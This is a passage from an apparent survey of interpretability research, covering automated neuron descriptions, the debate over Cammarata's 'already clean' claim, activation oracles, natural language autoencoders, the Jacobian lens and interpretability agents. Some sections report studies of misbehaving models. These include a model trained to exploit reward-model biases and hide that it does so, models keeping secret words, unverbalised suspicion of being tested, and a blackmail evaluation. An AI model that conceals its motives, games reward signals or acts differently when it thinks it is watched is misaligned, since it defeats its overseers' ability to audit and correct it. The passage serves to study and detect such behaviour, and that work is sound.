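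One commenter thought some harms might come from the way an AI system's actions spread through the world, and that nobody could find those by looking only at its internals. That is a fair limit on interpretability, but the essay's alternative of running the system is also limited. As Erik replied, developers can't safely learn whether a model would betray them by giving it a real chance to do so, and the model may recognise a fake one.

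## Automated descriptions of neurons, from 2023 to 2026

In the circuit studies, finding the important parts became very fast, but people still spent hours working out what each part did. Language models have been writing descriptions of neurons since 2023, and a company with enough compute can now get one for every neuron in a large model. It is harder to tell how much these descriptions explain. The share of neurons that researchers call understandable has risen from under 2% to about 90%, but their definition of "understandable" changed during that time.

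### The loop OpenAI built in 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The team, which worked at OpenAI, repeated the same steps for each neuron:

1. They ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neuron's activation on every token.
2. They showed GPT-4 passages where the neuron was active, together with the activations, and GPT-4 wrote a short description.
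3. They gave the description to a second run of GPT-4, which had to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text.
4. They scored the description by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

For example, one neuron's description was about movies, characters and entertainment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so it is 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "The movie star left Hollywood" are 0, 8, 4, 0 and 8. If the description is "the film industry", GPT-4 might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which gives a score of 0.91. If the description is "place names", it might predict 10 for "Hollywood" and 0 for everything else. That still gives 0.56, so a wrong description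 can score fairly well on a short text.

The team described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Only about 1.7% of the descriptions scored above 0.7, the level at which the predictions account for roughly half the variation in a neuron's activation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* quotes Jeff Wu, one of the researchers, as saying that most of the descriptions scored "quite poorly".

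This threshold didn't test whether a neuron had only one meaning. If a neuron fires rarely, and equally often and strongly on "blue" and on legal citations, a description that mentions only "blue" can score about 0.71, just enough to pass. A neuron with a single meaning could also fail because the description was vague or GPT-4 misjudged how strongly the neuron would respond to each word. So the result didn't show that the other 98% of neurons had several unrelated meanings.

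In OpenAI's summary of the same name, the team reported several ways to raise the scores. Stronger models wrote better descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions improved when it thought up possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Training the subject model with a different activation function (the rule that a neuron applies to its sum) also made its neurons easier to describe. But GPT-4 still did worse than people. Leo Gao, who was on the team, noticed that its descriptions tended to be too broad.

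The results were mixed evidence on whether more compute helps. Using a stronger describer improved the scores without any change to the method. But as The Decoder also reported, the method worked less well on larger subject models, which people most want to understand. Later in 2023, Anthropic concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for people to understand. Much of the field moved on to SAEs.

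### Models trained to write descriptions

Transluce, an AI research lab, continued to describe neurons. It kept OpenAI's two roles but trained a specialized model for each, one to write the descriptions and another to predict activations from them. This makes sense because even Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has nearly 460,000 neurons to describe.

A describer trained on scores from another model may learn wording that raises its scores without making its descriptions more accurate. The automation case study excluded AI judges because of this risk.

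Neurons with several meanings are hard for any method that asks for one description in a single attempt. If a neuron has three equally common meanings and fires rarely, a description of one of them can score at most about 0.58. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuronScope* that single-pass methods struggle with such neurons, and use several AI agents to interpret each one instead.

In November 2026 the public website Neuronpedia announced in its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community. That is 28 times as many neurons as OpenAI covered in 2023.

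A description can predict very well when a neuron fires and still leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron fires, from Transluce's work, doesn't mention John. Running the 2023 loop for longer wouldn't reveal the omission, because the loop scores a description only on how well it predicts when the neuron fires.

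### The cat-and-car neuron

The idea for OpenAI's loop came from Nick Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence that neurons mix unrelated things. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's image classifier from 2014. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in a 2020 paper he and Chris Olah presented it as a case of one neuron responding to unrelated concepts. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata had studied the model for thousands of hours, but said he saw the pattern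 within about five seconds once he looked for it.

A clever person can find something in common between almost any two things, so it matters that the new description also makes new predictions. If the neuron detects "V shapes", it should respond to a pool table, which "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect, and it should respond weakly to a cat-like animal with a blunt face. The neuron's other results reported in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* fit this reasonably well, since it fires on foxes' faces but not on a dobermann's.

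Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already responds to. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed two unrelated things, as a neuron would under superposition.

Researchers can check such a neuron's history in copies of the model saved during training, and Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way. But a history that makes sense afterwards may not help anyone predict what comes next. Knowing that a neuron detects "iy" wouldn't lead most people to expect it to detect "do it yourself" too. To use the neuron as a monitor, researchers would still need a list of its branches.

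He also has evidence from changing the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He trained versions of the same size and on the same data, but with more recent improvements to the architecture, and reports that 99 to 100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds of car.

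If networks mixed concepts because they had too few neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. So this result counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, assuming other people agree with Cammarata about which neurons are easy to interpret. It doesn't rule out superposition in language models, which may have far more concepts to represent. If Cammarata is right about language models too, researchers have used a lot of compute on SAEs to separate concepts in neurons that were mostly readable already.

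### What the percentages count

Cammarata's figures for language models drew the most attention. Using modern AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model whose neurons OpenAI had described in 2023. He now thinks about 70% of them have just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

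inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, defines a pole as each sign of a neuron's activation. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but many recent models use neurons that multiply two numbers together. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, and if they are 2 and −3, it is −6. The neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running vector. A negative activation therefore pushes in the opposite direction, and it may occur on quite different text.

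| Share | What Cammarata or OpenAI examined | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | All 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL | The description's predictions scored above 0.7 |
| About 70% | 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90% | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | The pole has one main job, often with related offshoots |

The difference between 1.7% and 70% doesn't measure progress, even though the model is the same, because the standard changed. In 2023 a computer checked whether a description predicted the neuron's activations word by word. In 2026 the standard was whether a neuron had one main meaning. A neuron that responds mainly to films could meet the newer standard but fail the older one if the description can't predict how strongly the neuron fires on each word. A neuron with two equal meanings could fail the newer standard but meet the older one, as "blue"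 and the legal citations show. With 500 neurons, chance alone would move a result of 70% by only about four percentage points either way, so the sample size is not the problem.

The figure for Qwen3-32B is even harder to compare because it counts poles rather than neurons. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Even those neurons may have two unrelated jobs, one for each pole. Counting poles is reasonable, since a researcher can always see whether an activation is positive or negative, but the figure does not mean that 90% of neurons have one meaning.

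The blogger thezvi makes the same point about comparing 1.7% with 90% in *I Can See Everything*, but still calls the essay an important contribution. A fair comparison would take very little compute. It would use the 2023 method to score both GPT-4's original descriptions and new descriptions of the same 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

### Objections and replies

Reactions to the essay were divided. One OpenAI employee thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that the people most excited were OpenAI employees who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* was hopeful, but warned that Cammarata could be wrong, or could be right about neurons and wrong about what follows from that.

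Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thought the essay was too generous about what counts as a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The Titanic neuron, for example, could be counted as having one meaning or several, because its weaker activations include stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period.

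Cammarata had conceded much of this in a note to the essay. He writes that the share of neurons with one job depends on how many weak activations a person includes and what they see as one thing. He didn't think a single score was very important, but early readers felt lost without one. He cares more about why different things share a neuron. On 30 October he also revised the passage about InceptionV1 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape, as Head Topics reports. The revised claim is more modest because "V shape" is no longer a complete description of what the neuron detects.

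His reply answers the scientific question better than the practical one. If all of a neuron's meanings are related, the network isn't mixing concepts arbitrarily. But a company that uses a neuron to watch for deception will get false alarms from the neuron's other meanings, even closely related ones.

Nanda also doubted that descriptions of neurons could guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, and far more combinations of three or more. Good descriptions of every neuron would not by themselves show which combinations matter.

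Cammarata is more hopeful about this. He compares the work to a crossword, in which each answer restricts the others, and thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out the parts people care about most. thezvi quotes his argument that a concept like "deception" probably consists of smaller parts that nobody can know without looking. Cammarata calls the strongest version of his claim, that this might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

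Other critics thought the essay had little to do with the hard problems. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, just as someone can know most of the words in a foreign language and still be unable to follow an argument in it.

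Several people wanted to wait for the technical paper that Goodfire had promised.

### The companion paper

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* on 10 November 2026. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP neurons into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them.

The team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of a neuron's influence seems to come from its strongest activations. This supports Cammarata's decision to give less attention to the weak ones, which cause many of the disputes about what counts as one meaning.

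They also traced which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections rather than by whether the activating texts look similar. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

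AI research agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. The team tested these descriptions in more demanding ways than OpenAI had in 2023:

- An AI judge used a description to tell passages where the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- When the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with those predicted from its description, they recovered 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
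- Text written from a description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of ten billion tokens.

The replacement test is the most informative because it measures whether a description preserves what the neuron does for the model. Heap and colleagues' experiment with random networks showed that readable, accurate labels are not enough. The replacement test is also close to the one Leo Gao wants for full explanations, although he wants to apply it to whole models. The 73% recovery is for one neuron at a time, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced thousands of neurons at once and the errors combined.

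The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is usually easy to tell apart from text about a particular subject. It would also be too low for a monitor. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flags would be false.

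*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) objects that results like these depend on which prompts the researchers study. People wanted interpretability partly to warn them about unexpected behaviour in new situations, where a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text could play another role. As with SAEs, a rare trigger might hardly appear even in a sample of ten billion tokens.

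### Fewer neurons in proportion, more in total

The companion paper's figures on weak activations all come from one model. inneratom-ai therefore measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but they have so many more neurons that the total still rose:

| Family (not mixture-of-experts) | Sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
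|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. If Cammarata's figures for Qwen3-32B also held for the largest Gemma 3, nobody would understand about 6,000 to 11,000 of the 286,000 neurons needed for a single token. A person couldn't read the other 275,000 or more descriptions for every token, so explaining everything a model does would require AI systems to read the descriptions as well as write them.

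The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also looked somewhat less sparse in this study, which weakens the original claim but doesn't overturn it. The 92.2% figure leaves out one expert that is always switched on. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of about 8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered this to 12%. The study doesn't test whether 90% of poles have one main job, but the group plans to test that next.

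Better support for Cammarata came from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The "John" neuron, for example, seems to have two unrelated meanings when judged only by the prompts that make it fire, but it adds the same name to the output in both cases.

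These neurons were also useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple search choose neurons, partly from their automatic descriptions. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could steer a model about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. These results would satisfy people who want practical tools, even if Nanda is right that a complete understanding is out of reach.

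### Better tools, better models or a better idea

GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, so larger subject models can't explain why Cammarata now understands so much more of it. They might explain part of the difference between 70% in GPT-2 XL and 90% in Qwen3-32B, since he expects bigger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. In the image models, though, he found that architecture made the difference, not size. OpenAI's team had likewise raised its scores by changing the activation function. Those improvements came from people designing models, usually for reasons other than interpretability.

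Stronger AI tools clearly helped. In one large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in base64 code. The combination looked arbitrary until he had the Bengali translated and the addresses decoded, which produced more words with "pr". Current AI models can do this for thousands of neurons, while few people could do it for even one. An earlier tool had also described the Titanic neuron as having several unrelated functions, because the tool looked only at the text before each activation and the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

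Cammarata found the V shape without any of this. He had looked at the same grid of pictures hundreds of times, and he saw the pattern as soon as he asked what one thing they might all share. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because the field had had enough compute to find the answer for years, but the people with the pictures believed that no answer existed. The change of standard also accounts for some of the rise in the percentages, though nobody can say how much until somebody scores old and new descriptions the same way.

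But AI systems might not have had to wait for Cammarata. In 2023, OpenAI was already using an automated loop to prompt GPT-4 for counterexamples, and a pool table is a good counterexample to "cats and cars". A similar loop for image models, run on enough pictures, might well have arrived at "V shapes" without anyone suspecting it beforehand. Somebody would still have had to think that describing neurons was worth the compute, and by the end of 2023 much of the field was training SAEs instead.

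## Training models to read activations directly

Even with a good description of every neuron, someone has to put the descriptions together. A more direct approach is to train a second language model, called a reader, to describe in words what the first model's activations contain. Researchers don't have to decide what the network's parts are, so this approach depends more on compute than the others do. Readers have uncovered some of the secrets that researchers planted in models, but their descriptions often include made-up content, and longer training hasn't fixed this.

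### One activation oracle, step by step

A 2024 method called LatentQA trained language models to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to a much wider range of questions. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study (the target) with some extra training. Getting an answer takes four steps:

1. A researcher runs the target on a prompt, such as a film review, and records its activation vectors at one layer.
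2. The researcher writes a question for the oracle, such as whether the review is positive, and puts one placeholder token in front of it for each recorded vector.
3. The oracle starts to process the question. After its second layer, the software adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own running vector at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle finishes the calculation and writes an answer.

If h is the oracle's vector at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, then

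new h = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v).

For example, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the software adds (0, 5), and the result is (3, 9). The recorded vector sets only the direction of the change, so one oracle can handle vectors of very different lengths.

The team needed training questions with known answers. It used about a million examples:

- 64,000 questions about instructions that a model had received before a conversation, such as what tone to adopt
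- 336,000 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true
- 600,000 exercises in predicting the words just before or after the recorded tokens

The prediction exercises need no labels because the answers are in the text, so a company can make as many as it can afford to run. Training took 10 hours on one GPU for a target model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 GPU-hours for one with 70 billion.

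### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues then tested their oracles on questions and models unlike any in the training data. One test, called Taboo, used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. When a model refused to reveal its word, a researcher asked the oracle instead. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. When the secret was a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool 52%.

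On one of the three secret-keeping tests, though, the oracle did worse than a method that doesn't use the model's internals, which is to write "The secret is" as if the user were speaking and let the model finish the sentence. The oracle's results also depend on which activations it receives. One oracle, trained only on the questions about instructions, scored 4.4% on Taboo when the team gave it the whole prompt's activations and 21.6% when they gave it a single token's. An auditor who didn't already know the answers couldn't tell which choice was better.

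An oracle can also get the right answer by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and answering from that text, which researchers call text inversion. To check for this, the team trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly named facts such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. So the oracles were extracting information that wasn't in the prompt. But the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the information the models had learned.

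### More examples and better questions

More training data generally helped. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task the team tested, oracles did best when trained on all three kinds of example. Variety helped even with the number of examples fixed at 400,000, as oracles trained on all three kinds beat those trained on two in most tests. Training on the full million examples did best overall. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35% on the biographies, and its score stayed about the same whichever mixture the team used. The team trained that oracle differently, so the results don't show how accuracy changes with the size of the target model.

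In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training questions without adding training tokens. They noticed that the activations often didn't contain the answers to the old questions, so training might have taught oracles to guess. For the new set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text.

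On the team's benchmark, where guessing scores 0, the new questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Other changes, such as reading five layers at once, brought it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the gains in capability marginal. They also trained oracles further on particular tasks, but these oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

Extra compute at inference can also make an oracle's answers more reliable. On one version of Taboo, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the team asked for ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, accepted words were right 94.3% of the time, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. This might be enough for an auditor looking for leads, but the lack of an accepted word is no evidence that a model is hiding nothing.

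### From activations to text and back

An activation oracle learns mostly from questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces a way to train a reader without such questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, takes one activation vector and describes it in ordinary language. The reconstructor, a copy of the target's earlier layers, learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone.

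Suppose the vector is (1, 0). If the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6) from one description, the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If it produces (0.6, 0.8) from another, the error is 0.8. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first and adjusts the reconstructor to get closer to the vector. If guessing the average vector gives an error of 1, the two descriptions explain 60% and 20% of the variance.

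A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up. The team therefore starts by training both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this, the NLA explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and training on reconstruction raises that to between 60% and 80%. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to the score. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 38% to 71% took 16 processors a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours.

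Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, although one rose only from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less accurately than the NLAs for two Haiku models, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. The three NLAs had different training budgets, so this isn't a fair test of model size, but it suggests that reconstruction scores are a poor way to compare NLAs for different models.

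### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

The team also used NLAs to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide it. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

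Agents with an NLA could find the cause without searching the model's training data. The team had not reliably seen this with earlier tools, and an SAE didn't reliably help. When agents could search only the early training data, which included the invented study, search worked well and the NLA added nothing. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

The NLA had some advantages that an auditor of an unfamiliar model might lack. The team started its training from a copy of the model that had the motive, and trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint because earlier research had found a relevant feature there. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the reward model.

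Another experiment looked for models that suspect they are being tested but don't say so. The team generated descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random tokens in each response, and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were flagged on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. On ordinary coding sessions, the rate was 4%. The rate rose when researchers pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", and stayed the same or fell when they made the prompts more realistic. The measure therefore seems to track something real, although a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% sure it is being tested.

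### Checks on invented text

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions from nearby tokens. More training compute made the descriptions more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

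The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code that hides the real information in the choice of words. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which tests NLAs by reversing individual claims, describes a case where reconstruction depends on a claim's wording even though the claim is false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones on average, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were true.

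The team had more success with experiments on the target model. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the NLA's description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The team changed the description to refer to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activation. About half the time, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead. This is good evidence that the description reflected a real plan, at least in this example.

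These checks leave a gap because researchers can compare a claim about the text with the text itself, but they usually can't look up what the model was "thinking". The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it might draw conclusions that the target model never drew. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out a similar problem with the reconstructor, which builds its vector from its own state after reading the description. That state differs from the target model's state when it processed the original text.

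A reader may also fail on a model that it wasn't trained for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs explain nearly as much variance on lightly retrained versions of the original model. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles also worked on retrained versions, but the retraining had changed only a few behaviours, and the researchers warn that real post-training changes much more. They cite earlier work in which readers could interpret a different model's activations, though models explained their own computations better.

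### When a better score stops meaning a better reader

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how longer training affects an NLA for Qwen3-8B. Every test score improved sharply in the first 100 training steps. By step 500, reconstruction was still improving, but the NLA had got worse at revealing how the model did mathematics without writing out the steps and at identifying when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that this information may help reconstruction little, so the verbalizer replaces it with details that help more. If they are right, training for longer, with no other changes, can make an NLA worse at some of its tasks.

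Detection of secret words and artificially inserted concepts, however, kept improving for most of the training. The descriptions also became substantially more accurate after 50 extra training steps in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. But using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is hard to mark as false.

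*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from Transluce, reports a similar problem. An encoder compresses activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder uses those concepts to predict the text that follows. All the training data is web text. The decoder's predictions improved steadily, but the concepts' readability levelled off or fell until the team added a second training goal that kept concepts in use. People can also check an answer against the list of concepts, which an ordinary oracle doesn't provide.

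NLAs take a lot of compute to use as well as to train. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. With 64 tokens in each group, the same transcript would need about 157 descriptions. Averaging helped reveal when a model was inventing facts, because the signs were spread over many tokens, but it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply.

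### Is a useful answer enough?

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to guess that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language, and they found such examples. This is the best case for activation readers, because the descriptions suggested an idea that people could check by other means. Once they had checked it, it didn't matter whether every detail in the descriptions was right or whether anyone knew how the NLA had produced them.

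Bauer and colleagues add that a general reader of activations may improve as language models do, unlike a mechanism that people work out by hand. Such readers could also be useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

Karvonen and colleagues set out much of the case against their own method, which they call "black-box interpretability" because it doesn't show how the oracle reached its answer. Researchers can switch off and test the parts of a circuit and use them again in later explanations, whereas an oracle gives them only a sentence, so they start from scratch on the next question. Barez and colleagues include models that read activations in their survey of mechanistic interpretability, but such a model alone does not meet their standard, which requires causal claims about the parts of the model being studied.

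Simpler methods may also give useful answers. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about writers, such as their native language. Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself, so the descriptions contained information that Qwen couldn't or wouldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen with the text alone. A company can give a small model's transcripts to a stronger model, though it can't do that for its strongest model. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a 2026 study in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

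Readers are least reliable for ruling things out. In one evaluation where a model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected the suspicion. The team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the written remark didn't mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted behaviour. A reader built from a copy of that model might then miss the information however long it trained.

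### A hypothesis from neuroscience

In July 2026 another Anthropic team published a method that reads words from activations without training a reader. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and that a small amount of information enters a shared workspace many processes can use. People can report this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. The team asked whether language models have something that plays the same role, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

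Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would change the words a model is likely to produce, now or later. The answer depends on the prompt, so the team averages it over 1,000 prompts. Suppose a nudge in one direction raises the score for "soccer" by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on three prompts. The average is 0.2, so the direction generally makes the model readier to say "soccer". A direction with effects of 0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 averages 0, so the lens ignores it. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is

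word scores = W × J × h,

where h is the activation, J is the table of average effects on the model's final layer, and W is the table that the model already uses to turn its final layer into word scores.

When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the "soccer" direction with the "rugby" direction made the model answer "rugby". The team also split the model's vectors for many concepts into a part made from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping the lens part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. A method could therefore explain about 93% of a concept's variance while losing the entire lens part, and with it nearly everything the model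 could report about the concept.

Scale played some role in the findings. The team studied large commercial models, and larger models tended to be better at representing a concept internally when told to while copying unrelated text. But the lens needs no second model or labelled data, and the tutorial *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens also refines the logit lens, a 2020 tool that skips the averaging and applies W directly to h. Gurnee and colleagues found that the older tool captures much of the same structure, though less reliably in earlier layers. Researchers could therefore have seen part of this structure years ago without a bigger budget.

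The neuroscience mattered more for deciding what to test. A team that only wanted a better logit lens would have had little reason to ask whether a model can hold citrus fruits in mind while copying a sentence about a painting. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic credits the brain theory with inspiring much of the work. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache, also influenced the experiments directly. Their *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) describes several rounds of discussion with Anthropic, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions.

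This supports the sceptics' view that progress can depend on a new hypothesis, although an AI system familiar with both neuroscience and interpretability might have made the same connection. The lens reads only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. The part of an activation it describes never accounts for more than 10% of the variance, so most of what the model computes still needs another explanation.

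## AI agents doing interpretability research

Each method so far automates one job, and a person still has to choose between the methods and decide what the results mean. A research agent is a language model that makes those choices too. It can run experiments, read the results and decide what to try next. Several teams built such agents for interpretability in 2026. The agents can run most of the experiments, and their explanations are often sensible, but it is hard to tell at scale which explanations are right.

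### One agent at work

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the part of circuit analysis that fast search programs leave to people. Their agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, receives a list of the components in a circuit and has to work out what each one does. For an attention head in the indirect-object circuit, it goes through these steps:

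1. It studies which words the head attends to in ten sample prompts, along with readings from the logit lens.
2. It writes down three to five hypotheses about the head's job.
3. It designs experiments to choose between them. To find out whether the head works only in sentences about giving, for example, it wrote the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to".
4. Another program runs the experiments, and the agent uses the results to revise its hypotheses.
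5. It either plans another round or stops and reports a short description with its main evidence.

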